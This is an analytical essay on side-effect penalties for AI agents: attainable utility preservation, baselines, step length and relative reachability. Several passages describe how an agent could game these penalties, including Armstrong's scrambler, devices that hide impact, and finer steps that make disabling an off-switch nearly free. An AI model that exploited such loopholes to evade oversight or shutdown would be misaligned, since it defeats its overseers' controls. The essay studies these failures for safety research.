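The vase room shows how a few goals can be enough. Suppose each goal assigns a random number to each of the room's four states, and the robot's score, without discounting, is the number of the state where it ends up. Breaking the vase lowers the best attainable score whenever the highest number belongs to one of the two states with an intact vase, which happens half the time. With five random goals, the chance that breaking the vase lowers the best attainable score for at least one of them is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 percent.

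### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns of living cells, and its side-effect score rises when it disturbs green ones. Auxiliary rewards that assigned a random number to each state would have been far too hard to learn from. Instead, the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network then learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, which was the only auxiliary reward. The penalty became an average over auxiliary goals, with no scaling term.

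One goal was again enough to reduce side effects, but the size of the reduction varied by task. On the easiest building task, the agent had 28 percent of the side effects of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. On a harder one with randomly appearing cells, it had 39 percent of the side effects and earned 111 percent of the reward. The penalty helped less on a building task with more green cells, where the agent had 63 percent of the side effects and earned less reward, and on the removal task, where it had about three quarters of the side effects.

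On the easiest task, increasing the number of goals from one to four raised the side-effect score from 2.2 to 3.8 and cut the reward from 31 to 10. With eight goals, the side-effect score fell to 1.3, but the agent earned almost no reward. These results surprised Turner and colleagues because extra goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. Correlated values may explain why one goal helps, but they don't explain why four goals did worse than one.

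### What the maximum protects

Neither study varied the action list, but the formula implies that a second copy of "through" would get the same penalty as the original. Q-values assume the best available action at every later step, and the copy can't change how good that action is, so every Qᵢ stays the same. The same holds for a thousand copies, and for near-duplicates whose results are almost equally good for every auxiliary goal. Nobody has to merge actions or decide how to divide probabilities among them.

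Learning weakens this slightly. In the gridworlds, the agent explored at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 episodes, and copies of an action change how often it tries each one. That affects how fast the estimates improve, but not the values they approach with unlimited exploration. In SafeLife the effect could last, because the random exploration also determines the auxiliary goal. If the action list had many copies of "move left", the network would train on different views of the game and might learn to compress them into a different number.

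Listing a coin toss as an action can also change the penalty. Suppose that a wobbling vase will fall and break with probability 1/2 if the robot does nothing, and that the robot has only one move, which it can use to steady the vase or smash it. With "vase whole" and "vase broken" as auxiliary goals, waiting gives each a value of 1/2, while steadying or smashing changes both values by 1/2, for a penalty of 1. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between steadying and smashing therefore gets a penalty of 1 either way. If "toss a coin, then steady or smash" is listed as a single action, its Q-values are both 1/2 and its penalty is 0. One could defend the zero, since the coin toss leaves the vase with the same chances as waiting. But the same behavior gets a different penalty depending on how the actions are listed, and listing the mixture as one action never increases the penalty.

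### Moving the label

The no-op is not protected in this way. For example, the ordinary vase room, without discounting or scaling, could have two auxiliary goals, one that gives a reward of 1 if the vase is whole at the end and another that gives a reward of 1 if it is broken.

| Action | Best result for "whole" | Best result for "broken" | Penalty if "wait" is the no-op | Penalty if "through" is the no-op |
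|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Around | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Through | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Waiting leaves both goals attainable, because the robot can still break the vase later. With "wait" as the no-op, the robot takes the detour if λ is above 0.1. With "through" as the no-op, it earns 1 for breaking the vase and 0.9 − λ for sparing it, so increasing λ makes the detour less attractive. Dividing by the scale doesn't fix this, because the scale is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The division halves the penalty for breaking the vase and leaves the penalty for sparing it unchanged.

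Mislabeling the no-op is harmful only if the labeled action changes what the agent can achieve. If the designer marks "around" as the no-op, all three penalties are the same as with "wait", because the two actions preserve the same options.

Branching can create a menu that has no waiting action to label as the no-op. In the two-stage vase room, "move" incurs no penalty, since both goals are still attainable after it. But the second menu contains only "around" and "through", and the formula needs a no-op there too. The designer can carry over the values of waiting from the first menu, which gives "through" its old penalty of 1. The designer can instead label one of the two routes as the no-op, but this gives the right result only if they choose the right route.

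### Armstrong's scrambler

Soon after Turner proposed an early version of the penalty, Stuart Armstrong described a device, called a scrambler, that moves the label while the agent is running. The scrambler sits between the agent and the outside world and does nothing until one of the agent's actions switches it on. It then replaces each action with another from the list, following a rule that looks random but the agent can predict.

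The early version compared futures in which the agent issued only no-ops after its first action. With the scrambler on, those no-ops become arbitrary actions in the world, so the penalty for switching it on is usually huge. Armstrong thought this penalty was a mistake, because switching on the scrambler changes nothing in the outside world. The agent can still do everything it could do before, including taking no action, by issuing the action that the scrambler will turn into the one it wants. He compared this to translating the agent's actions into another language.

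Turner replied that the penalty should be high because the program defines doing nothing as issuing the no-op, and the agent can no longer carry out that plan. A scrambler that swapped only actions other than the no-op would incur a penalty of about zero. Armstrong accepted this, but concluded that the penalty measured something subtly different from what people think. He didn't expect the agent to behave badly as a result, except perhaps if somebody blackmailed it with the scrambler.

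The one-step formula published in 2019 gives the opposite result, and the agent behaves badly. The formula assumes optimal action after the first step, and an agent that can predict the scrambler can still achieve every auxiliary goal, so switching the scrambler on incurs no penalty. From then on, the baseline is whatever the scrambler turns the no-op into. Suppose it will turn the robot's next "wait" into "through". The robot issues "wait" and breaks the vase, but is not penalised because its action is the same as the no-op. It collects its reward of 1 one step late, which is still better than 0.9 for the detour if the discount factor is above 0.9. The planning version would penalise switching the scrambler on, as long as at least one of the no-ops it simulates becomes "through".

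### Three kinds of inaction

Instead of relying on a label, a designer could define inaction as switching the agent off for one step, as Krakovna and colleagues do, or as never activating it, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. Lindner and colleagues point out that never deploying an agent differs slightly from having it present and doing nothing, because its presence alone can influence its environment.

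The definitions can disagree about a single vase. A humanoid robot stands beside it, and its motors keep the robot upright.

| Meaning of "inaction" | What happens to the vase | Can moving a label change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The listed action "hold still" | stays whole | yes |
| Power off for one step | may break when the robot topples | no |
| Never deployed | stays whole | no |

Switching off is a physical event, so relabelling or cloning actions doesn't change it, and it also defeats the scrambler. But it can be disruptive, and its effect depends on how long a step lasts. There is also a practical problem, because an agent learns Q-values from experience. Somebody would have to cut its power now and then during training, or model what would happen.

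Using the world where the robot was never deployed as the baseline causes the problem seen in the *Offset* task. In that world, the vase breaks at the end of the conveyor belt, so an agent that tries to stay close to it puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing step by step removes this incentive, but Lindner and colleagues show that it also removes the incentive to undo effects that people want undone. For example, a robot that goes shopping has to open the front door, and the wind may then knock over a vase indoors. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. They conclude that neither baseline distinguishes the undoing that people want from the undoing that they don't.

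### Bennett on most ways of moving

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to distinguish doing from not doing without relying on words. In *Positive and Negative Relevance* (Bennett, 1983), he imagines a sceptic who invents the verb "to ose", meaning not to close. A crossing keeper who fails to close a gate has "osed" it, which sounds like an action. If the distinction depended on which verbs a language has, it would only be a matter of labelling, like calling one of a robot's actions the no-op.

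Bennett's answer, in *Negation and Abstention*, compares two stories. In one, a man pushes a vehicle down a slope and it rolls over a cliff. In the other, the vehicle is already rolling, and he fails to put a rock in its way. Bennett represents all the ways the man could have moved at that moment as points in a square. Movements that push the vehicle fill only a tiny part of the square, while movements that leave the rock where it is fill nearly all of it. A fact about someone's conduct is *negative* if the movements that would make it true fill nearly the whole square, and positive if they fill very little of it.

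Bennett's account can make keeping still an action. He describes a man, Henry, in a sealed room full of metallic dust. If Henry stays motionless for two minutes, dust will settle and close an electric circuit, but any movement will prevent this. Because almost every way of moving keeps the circuit open, Bennett's account implies that Henry *makes* it close by keeping still. Critics regard this as a counterexample. Bennett accepts the result and suggests imagining Henry sweating with the effort. An impact penalty based on his account would compare Henry with someone who fidgets.

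The account needs a way to measure parts of the square. Bennett proposed pairing each movement that would place the rock with an "echo", a similar movement that just fails to place it. Many movements are left over, so failing to place the rock must cover more of the square. Fiona Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, objects that pairing can't compare the sizes of infinite sets, since one can pair the numbers between 0 and 1 with all the real numbers. Comparing how specific two descriptions are doesn't work either. "He moves his head up" and "he moves his head down" seem equally specific, but there may be many more detailed ways of bringing the head down.

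Woollard's replacement records how far each muscle has extended at each moment. The distance between two movements is the square root of the sum of their squared differences over all muscles and over time. One set of movements is larger than another if covering it takes more balls of the same radius, however small the radius. This gives the expected result for the rock, as would almost any sensible measure, because the difference in size is enormous.

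In closer cases, the answer depends on the measure. Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, considers someone who moves at more than half their top speed. The possible velocities form a disc, and those below half speed fill an inner disc with a quarter of the area, the same fraction that the midpoint method gives for Bertrand's chord. Running fast therefore covers three quarters of the possibilities and counts as negative, which Pruss thinks is quite wrong. If we spread the possibilities evenly over speeds instead of velocities, running fast covers exactly half.

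The robot that picks a heading towards the vase has the same problem. If "most" means more than half, hitting the vase counts as not doing anything in particular when headings are measured by angle (59 percent), but the case is undecided when they are measured by crossing points (50 percent). Bennett's stricter wording, "nearly the whole", would leave both cases undecided, so the designer would still have no baseline.

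The account is also vulnerable to cloning when the list of movements is short. Woollard mentions an almost paralysed man who can leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it down further. Pressing calls the nurse either way, so two of his three movements call her, and calling her seems to count as an omission. Woollard suggests that a better account of which movements are possible avoids this. For a robot, that would mean deciding again which movements belong on the list.

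Bennett didn't intend his distinction as a guide to what is safe or permissible. He thought it had no moral significance in itself, though Woollard disagrees. A designer who uses it as a baseline would be relying on it for a purpose that Bennett thought it couldn't serve.

### Default actions in definitions of harm

Researchers who define harm mathematically have the same problem with a different name. On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make this precise by comparing an action a with a default action ā:

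harm(a) = expected value of max{0, U(ā) − U(a)},

where U is the person's utility and both terms concern the same person in the same circumstances. The agent then maximises utility minus λ times harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80 percent and kills the others. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients survive. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody. The second harms 10 percent of patients, because half of the 20 percent it kills would have recovered untreated.

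A different default changes the figures. A doctor who gives no treatment harms 30 percent of patients if the default is the first treatment, because survival falls from 80 to 50 percent, but harms nobody if the default is no treatment. The appendices of *Counterfactual harm* use the first default for a doctor who neglects clinical guidelines and the second for a passer-by with no duty of care. Similarly, Alice doesn't harm Bob by not giving him golf clubs, unless she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them. Her obligation differs between the two cases, but she may move in exactly the same way in both, so Bennett's measure doesn't distinguish them.

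Richens and colleagues don't offer a general method for choosing the default, and they see the freedom to choose it as an advantage. In another of their examples, an AI assistant can multiply a client's investment by any factor from 0 to 20. The default is to leave the investment alone, a factor of 1. A programmer who used action 0 as the no-op would compare every action with wiping out the investment.

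The default matters only because harm counts for more than benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus the default's. If harm and benefit had equal weight, the same amount would be subtracted from every action's score, so the default would cancel out of comparisons between actions, as the random baseline did when the deviation measure kept its sign.

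Another option is to set a default level of wellbeing, as *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) does with its *default utility*. This level is not on the list of actions, so cloning or relabelling actions can't affect it. But the verdicts still depend on the level chosen, and the paper acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about the right level in a case of euthanasia.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to decisions over time. They subtract β times the *harm rate*, the share of people who do worse under the chosen action than they would have done under a reference action. In their opening example, four patients face a second round of treatment. Surgery has an average outcome of 3 and medication 2.75, but surgery is worse for half of the patients. With medication as the reference, surgery is the better choice only if β is below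 0.5. With surgery as the reference, surgery has no penalty and the higher average, so it is better for every β. When β is above 0.5, changing the reference therefore reverses the choice, as in the vase room.

Li and colleagues protect against this by ordering the actions in advance, for instance by how aggressive or costly a treatment is. That gives a designer a reason to make medication the reference. The ordering is less clear in their test on data from 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, where they sorted the drugs into four combinations, numbered 0 to 3, and used combination 0 as the reference. The penalty reduced the estimated harm rate from 27 percent to between 6.5 and 13 percent, depending on β and on an assumption about how outcomes under different treatments are correlated. Combination 0 is itself a treatment, so these rates measure harm relative to one set of drugs rather than to no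 drugs. Numbering the combinations differently while keeping 0 as the reference could have changed the harm rates for the same patients taking the same drugs.

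## Attainable utility preservation when one action is cut into several

When a designer chooses the length of a time step, they also choose how long the no-op lasts. Doing nothing for a minute can leave a room in a very different state than doing nothing for a hundredth of a second. When Turner first proposed attainable utility preservation in 2018, he wrote that the formulation "holds no matter the action granularity" and gave a short argument that finer steps can only make the penalty stricter. But that argument depends on how the 2018 penalty differs from the formula he published with colleagues a year later.

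### Waiting out the plan

In the 2018 version, the agent evaluates a whole plan, such as opening a door, walking across the room and sitting down. To calculate the penalty for one action, it compares two futures. In one, it follows the plan up to and including that action, then waits until the plan's time is up. In the other, it starts waiting one action earlier. For opening the door, it compares "open, wait, wait" with "wait, wait, wait", and for walking, it compares "open, walk, wait" with "open, wait, wait". The agent calculates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal from the end of each future.

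For a single goal, let vₖ be the best result the agent could still attain after carrying out the first k actions and waiting out the rest. A plan of n actions then has a total penalty of

|v₁ − v₀| + |v₂ − v₁| + … + |vₙ − vₙ₋₁|.

Turner also needed a unit for this total. He imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending that signal is the *unit of impact*. Turner scores a plan by dividing its total penalty, in units, by a budget N and subtracting the result from the plan's utility. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so the agent never chooses a plan whose penalty exceeds N units. Turner suggested starting with a small N and raising it slowly until the agent does something useful.

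An agent could cheat by making the paperclip signal more disruptive, which would enlarge the unit. To prevent this, Turner proposed a prohibitive penalty of 1.01 on any action the agent expects to enlarge the unit. A commenter objected that this would probably rule out half of all actions, a serious problem for an agent with a small set of fine-grained actions. Turner called the objection "a great point".

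### Stricter, but not the same

Turner's argument holds the agent's abilities fixed and changes only how often the designer takes stock. Suppose that one interval runs from v₀ to v₂, and the designer adds a check at v₁. By the triangle inequality,

|v₂ − v₀| ≤ |v₁ − v₀| + |v₂ − v₁|.

This holds for every auxiliary goal, so an extra check can raise the total penalty but can't lower it. The paperclip signal is still a single action, so the total in units can't fall either.

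This addresses Turner's worry that almost any step length might be too lenient, but the penalty still depends on how the action is divided. If the attainable value goes from 10 to 6 and then to 9, the penalty is 1 if the robot takes one action and 4 + 3 = 7 if it takes two. The robot can do the same things in both cases, so new abilities can't explain the larger penalty.

The increase can also change which route the robot takes. Suppose the detour in the vase room passes behind a sofa, and a robot that stopped there would take a long time to get out. The values below are in units of impact, for a single auxiliary goal.

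| Route | Value at the start, halfway and at the end | Penalty as one action | Penalty as two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around | 10, 6, 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Through | 10, 8, 8 | 2 | 2 |

With N = 3 and each crossing graded as one action, the detour scores 0.9 − 1/3, or 0.57, and breaking the vase scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, so the robot takes the detour. With each crossing graded as two actions, the detour scores −1.43 and breaking the vase still scores 0.33. No value of N would make the robot take the detour with this grading. If a designer raised N slowly, the first useful thing the robot did would be to break the vase.

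The higher penalty can be defended, because Turner wanted to penalise plans that would have a high impact if somebody disabled the agent partway through, and a robot that might lose power behind the sofa is taking a risk. But the designer should then want enough checks to catch every such risk, and a coarse description misses some. A commenter on the later formula made this point with an agent that submits three actions at a time. If the first lowers attainable values dangerously and the third raises them dangerously, the two changes cancel and the agent isn't penalised for either. Turner replied that impact accumulates over the whole course of the agent's actions, and that finer and finer descriptions should approach a well-defined limit.

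For the 2018 penalty, that limit is the total amount by which the attainable value rises and falls during the plan. In the sofa example it is 7, provided the value falls steadily to 6 and then rises steadily to 9. Once a description includes a check at every turning point, refining it further doesn't change the penalty, but the designer has to know where the turning points are.

Turner left open whether a penalty needs to be invariant to step length. He noted that penalising only the difference made by the whole plan would come closer to invariance, but the agent would then change its plan partway. In the sofa example, the penalty for the whole detour is 1 unit at the start, or 1/3 after dividing by N = 3. This is less than the detour's reward of 0.9, so the robot sets off. Once it is behind the sofa, the rest of the plan would raise the attainable value from 6 to 9, so the penalty is 3/3.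 This is more than the reward, so the robot stops there, in the worst of the three positions.

### The one-step penalty

The 2019 formula leaves out the waiting and compares each action with a single no-op. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that the penalty approximates a distance between the states that follow the action and those that follow the no-op. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so one might expect the 2018 argument to carry over. But the distances don't join up. If a long action consists of A followed by B, the formula measures:

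- for one long action, the distance from "A, B" to "wait, wait"
- for two short actions, the distance from "A" to "wait", plus the distance from "A, B" to "A, wait"

Connecting the two with the triangle inequality requires the distance from "A, wait" to "wait, wait". The one-step formula measures the distance before that extra wait, when the effect of A may still be small.

In the off-switch task, if one long step replaced the two steps before shutdown, the no-op would last until shutdown, and the penalty for disabling the switch would be about 250 instead of 1. Cutting that long step in half therefore makes the penalty far more lenient, which the 2018 argument had seemed to rule out.

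In the planning version, successive terms share an end point again, because the extra no-ops run up to the ninth time step and the simulated futures all end at the same moment. In a deterministic world, finer steps then can't lower the unscaled total for a plan that fits within this period, as long as the designer keeps the end of the period at the same clock time. If the steps are cut to a quarter of a second and there are still only nine, they cover 2.25 seconds, and the simulation might stop before the shutdown it was supposed to detect.

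Turner's 2018 proposal already contained something like the one-step penalty. He suggested computing the penalty both immediately after the action and after the wait, and using the larger one. The triangle argument applies only to the penalty computed after the wait.

### Very short steps

As Tallec and colleagues proved, the difference that a single action makes to a Q-value shrinks with the step length, provided that the value changes smoothly with the state. The computer scientist Leemon Baird had noticed the effect in the 1990s. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for a step of length h, which also holds when the world is partly random:

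Q(s, a) − V(s) = [H(s, a) + V(s) · log γ] · h + smaller terms.

Here V(s) is the value of the state, and H(s, a) describes how holding action a affects reward and value per unit of time. Subtracting the same expression for the no-op removes the V terms. The penalty for one step under the i-th auxiliary goal is therefore roughly

|Hᵢ(s, a) − Hᵢ(s, ∅)| · h.

A step one tenth as long has about one tenth of the penalty, but there are ten times as many steps, so the total approaches a fixed amount as the steps get shorter. For example, suppose driving drains a robot's battery and lowers an attainable value by 0.2 per second compared with waiting. The total penalty for ten seconds of driving is 2, whether the robot acts once or a hundred times per second.

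Other effects are abrupt. In the vase room, the value of the goal "vase whole at the end" drops from 1 to 0 on the step when the robot hits the vase, however short that step is. Disabling an off-switch well before its deadline is a third case, because the agent could still do it one step later.

| Conduct | Steps with a penalty | Penalty per step as steps get shorter | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
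| Draining the battery | all | shrinks in proportion | approaches a fixed amount |
| Hitting the vase | one | stays at 1 | stays at 1 |
| Disabling the switch early | one | shrinks in proportion | approaches zero |

The one-step penalty therefore works well for both gradual and sudden damage, but it fails to register actions whose effects the agent could also cause a moment later.

The scale can undo this. If the designer divides by the attainable values after a no-op, the scale barely changes as steps get shorter. But if they divide by the penalty of a mild action that also lasts one step, the numerator and the scale shrink together. Each short step then gets the same penalty as a long one did, so cutting each step into ten multiplies the total penalty by ten. Turner's paperclip device avoids this because it makes a whole paperclip in response to one signal, however short the agent's steps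 are.

A version that Turner proposed in 2020 has the same weakness as the short mild action. It uses the agent's own reward as the only auxiliary goal, penalises only increases, and divides the penalty by how much worse the no-op is than the best action. He chose this scale so that the penalty wouldn't vanish when one step of inaction makes little difference, but it makes the penalty about λ for every step along the agent's best path. In the off-switch task, the agent stopped disabling the switch once λ exceeded 0.125. Cutting each move in two, with everything else unchanged, would have roughly halved that threshold. Multiplying λ by the step length corrects this.

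Tallec and colleagues point out that when the error in learned Q-values is much larger than the step length, the error decides how the actions rank. Because an impact penalty takes the absolute value, such errors also add to the penalty whether they are positive or negative. Suppose the estimated difference from the no-op is equally likely to be 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low. With steps of a hundredth of a second, ten seconds of driving has a true penalty of 0.002 per step, or 2 in total. The robot's estimate averages 0.01 per step, or 10 in total. Ten seconds of harmless fidgeting also gets an estimate of 10. Only the no-op gets zero, because the formula compares it with itself.

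Baird's remedy was to learn the difference already divided by the step length, which he called the advantage:

A(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / h.

This stays about the same size as h shrinks. Tallec and colleagues built a deep-learning version that performed similarly over a wide range of step lengths, while ordinary deep Q-learning failed when the steps were small. For an impact penalty, a designer could learn an advantage for each auxiliary goal and subtract h · Σ |Aᵢ(s, a) − Aᵢ(s, ∅)| at each step. Multiplying by h would then shrink the effect of errors in the advantages along with the penalty.

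The penalty compares *average* results, and this matters when an action is cut into shorter steps. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that the distance between whole distributions of results can shrink as slowly as the square root of the step length h. If a designer penalised any change in the distribution, and not only in its average, making the steps a hundred times shorter could therefore make the total penalty ten times larger.

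### Rescaling the discount

All of this assumes that the designer rescales the discount factor, from 0.996 for one-second steps to about 0.9996 for steps of a tenth of a second. Leaving it at 0.996 would reduce how far ahead the agent looks from about four minutes to 25 seconds.

The mistake makes an impact penalty penalize ordinary movement. Suppose the only auxiliary goal rewards being at a certain spot in the next room, and the robot takes a step towards it. If we divide the change in attainable value by the attainable value after a no-op, the penalty for that step is 1/γ − 1.

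| Steps per second | Discount factor per step | Penalty per step | Penalty for one second of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.9996 (rescaled) | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.996 (unchanged) | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.996 (unchanged) | 0.4% | 40% |

Turner and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied γ in their gridworlds without changing the step length. Low values led to a substantial penalty just for moving, because the auxiliary Q-values then depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. With 100 steps per second and γ still at 0.996, the discount over a full second is 0.67, so γ is effectively lower.

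In the task with the crate, the best value of γ was about 0.996. Performance fell as γ rose further towards 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values. Rescaling keeps the penalty's meaning, but it also pushes γ towards 1, which may make the penalty harder to learn.

### Doing nothing at the wheel

The length of a no-op matters most when doing nothing is dangerous. Commenters on the 2018 proposal described an agent driving on a highway, where letting go of the wheel would cause a crash. Turner suggested treating the whole ride as one action, in which the agent activates a self-driving car that takes the passenger to the destination.

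Suppose that a crash would lower an attainable value from 10 to 0. The agent starts at home with the car parked, so v₀ is 10. Once the car is on the highway, following the plan so far and then waiting ends in a crash, so the value is 0 until the car is parked again at the end. The 2018 penalty is 10 when the value falls and 10 when it rises again, for a total of 20. If the ride is graded as a single action, the penalty is 0, as in the sofa example, where the value fell by less. The proposal helps only if the single action begins at home. If it begins on the highway, the no-op still leads to a crash, and the penalty is 10 however the designer divides the ride.

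Turner knew that his measure discourages plans in which pausing partway would be harmful, even if the finished plan is harmless. In one of his gridworlds, the agent had to cross the path of a moving dog. It put off crossing until near the end of its plan, when there was little waiting time left to simulate.

Krakovna raised several objections to treating the ride as one action. A single penalty for a long ride makes it hard for the agent to learn which part of its behavior caused the impact. The baseline also becomes the world in which the ride never began, so the agent is penalized for other people's reactions to the car and has a reason to prevent those reactions. Finally, a designer can't always predict when doing nothing will have irreversible effects.

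Her last objection was about incentives. The penalty for staying on the road grows with the harm a crash would do, because staying on the road prevents that harm. If the reward for arriving stays the same while the number of people at the roadside grows, the penalty eventually exceeds the reward, and the agent lets go of the wheel. She thought an impact measure should distinguish between causing an event and preventing it.

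Turner replied that driving somebody normally is one kind of action, and that the ordinary penalty was too harsh on it. He thought designers could avoid the problem by keeping the agent somewhere that doing nothing is safe, such as a lab, and by raising the budget gradually. He relied on a separate rule to counter the incentive to control other people, though he admitted that needing another component to prevent each problem "should indeed give us pause".

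The one-step penalty depends on the length of a step. Suppose a crash becomes unavoidable after two seconds without steering. With steps of three seconds, a no-op always leads to a crash, so each steering action gets a penalty of 10. A half-hour ride has 600 of these actions, for a total penalty of 6,000. Dividing by the attainable values after a no-op makes the penalty even larger, since these values are close to zero after a crash. With steps of a tenth of a second, the agent could stop steering for one step and still recover, so the penalty for steering is almost zero.

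Shorter steps seem to solve the driving problem, but for the same reason they also lower the penalty for disabling an off-switch. In both cases, the agent loses nothing by waiting one step, so acting and waiting differ little under the formula. The formula doesn't distinguish an action that keeps a car on the road from one that stops people from correcting the agent.

Another suggestion, from a later discussion, was to compare both outcomes with the state just before the action. Braking would then count as a small change and killing a pedestrian as a large one. But being shut down is also a large change from the current state, so the agent would have a strong reason to avoid it.

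### Judging each action by whether it helps

Turner relied on a separate rule, *intent verification*, which was meant to catch plans that game the penalty. For instance, an agent might build a device that keeps its attainable values constant while it pursues its own goal without limit. Turner reasoned that building such a device must include some step that doesn't further the agent's goal. With fine-grained actions, the rule puts a prohibitive penalty of 1.01 on any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects for its goal compared with doing nothing.

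He saw that this wouldn't work for actions as large as "go to the store and buy food", which could help with the goal overall and still contain a trick. For such large actions, he suggested letting the agent choose only between doing nothing and the best action for its goal.

Armstrong objected that the fine-grained rule can't distinguish trickery from restraint, because any plan that stops short of maximising the goal contains, at a fine enough scale, individual actions that hold the goal back. He imagined a machine that asks an agent how many paperclips to make. The agent answers "one", and when the machine asks whether it is sure it doesn't want more, the agent confirms. Confirming is a bad move for an agent that wants paperclips, but it is what a low-impact agent should do. Armstrong compared this with a machine that asks whether the agent is sure it doesn't want help in evading its penalty.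 He thought the rule treats both answers alike.

Turner replied that the rule compares each action with doing nothing, not with the best possible action. Making one paperclip is better than making none, so gentle plans should pass. He accepted that how far this holds was an open question, and the two agreed to continue in private.

The formula supports Armstrong more than Turner's reply suggests. It scores doing nothing by the best the agent could still achieve *afterwards*. If the agent waits when the machine asks for confirmation, it can still ask for more paperclips on the next step, so confirming can score lower than waiting. But if the machine took a new order at every step and the agent could order one paperclip with a single action, ordering would leave it with one more paperclip than waiting, so the order would pass the rule as a single action even though it may fail when split into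 two.

Another commenter found that the rule can also delay a plan. If an agent in a predictable world can carry out its plan at any time before a deadline, starting now is no better than starting later, so the rule blocks the first step until the last possible moment. Turner agreed, but didn't expect such situations to be common.

### Counting only the final state

One way to remove the dependence on step length is to ignore everything between the start and the end. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) propose *distance-impact penalties*, which are built from a measure of distance between states. They prove that the size of these penalties depends only on the agent's final impact. In gridworld experiments, the penalties prevented side effects while letting the agent complete its task. They also give conditions under which the agent's best policy stays the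 same even if the designer gets the penalty somewhat wrong.

A simple way to get a total of this kind is to keep the sign of each change. If D is the distance from the baseline, the detour behind the sofa takes D from 0 to 4 and back to 1. The robot pays 4 on the way in and gets 3 back on the way out, for a total of 1, and extra checks along the way can't change this. With discounting, the designer can charge γ · D(after) − D(before) for each step. Everything except the ends then cancels, and the discounted total after n steps is

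γⁿ · Dₙ − D₀.

With the discount factor rescaled, γⁿ depends only on how much time has passed, so refinement leaves the total unchanged.

*Potential-based reward shaping* uses this same form to give an agent hints during training without changing which policy is best, but this works only if the potential is zero when an episode ends. An impact penalty has to break that condition because the designer wants to penalise the distance at the end. In a task that never ends, the remaining term shrinks to zero and the penalty has no effect on what the agent should do. If the agent can delay the end of the episode, it can reduce its penalty. With γ = 0.996, a delay of 100 steps reduces the penalty for a broken vase by a third.

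A penalty that ignores the path also ignores what happens along it. A robot that takes someone's vase for the afternoon and returns it before the episode ends receives no penalty for the hours the owner went without it. The penalty for driving from home to work is small, no matter how dangerous it would have been to stop on the highway, unless the agent expects someone to switch it off on the way.

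An inaction baseline can also leave the agent with an incentive to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. The agent incurs the penalty for the difference once instead of at every step, but it can still avoid it by returning the vase before the episode ends.

Some damage also happens after the last step. If a robot leaves a vase teetering on the edge of a shelf, the vase is still intact in the final state. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing, and compare the results. A designer could add the same simulation to a final-state penalty, but would then need a no-op again and would have to decide how long to run the simulation.

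## Relative reachability and the counting of future states

A penalty on the final state needs a measure of how far apart two states are. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares two states by what the agent can still bring about from each. Adding a duplicate action can't change what the agent can bring about. But the measure averages over a list of states, which the designer also has to write.

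### Reachability and its average loss

The *reachability* of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9 and a state two steps away has 0.81. A state the agent can never reach has zero. With γ = 1, which Krakovna and colleagues call the undiscounted case, reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to y.

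The simplest deviation measure built from this is *unreachability*, or 1 − R(current state; baseline state). Its weakness is that a single irreversible action already brings it to its maximum of 1. An agent that has broken one vase then has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max{R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0},

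where |S| is the number of states. The formula counts losses and ignores gains. In the vase room without discounting, a robot that goes through the vase can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase, so d is 2/4. Going around loses nothing.

Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but not in proportion. If each vase is either whole or broken, the first breakage makes half of all states unreachable, the second makes half of the remainder unreachable, and so on. The penalty for breaking k vases is therefore 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and less than 1 for a hundred.

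### Sushi, vase and box

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in small gridworlds, along with the attainable utility measure, which uses auxiliary goals in place of states. They tried each measure with three baselines. The *Sushi* gridworld is the restaurant with the customer's dish. *Vase* resembles the *Offset* task from the tests of attainable utility preservation, and the agent should keep a rescued vase off the belt. *Box* resembles the *Options* task from the same tests, and the agent should avoid getting a box stuck in a corner. The results are averages over 20 random seeds, using the best of eight penalty weights for each combination.

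| Deviation measure | Fails with starting-state baseline | Fails with inaction baseline | Fails with stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box, and Vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | none |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase (mixed results when counting only losses) | none |

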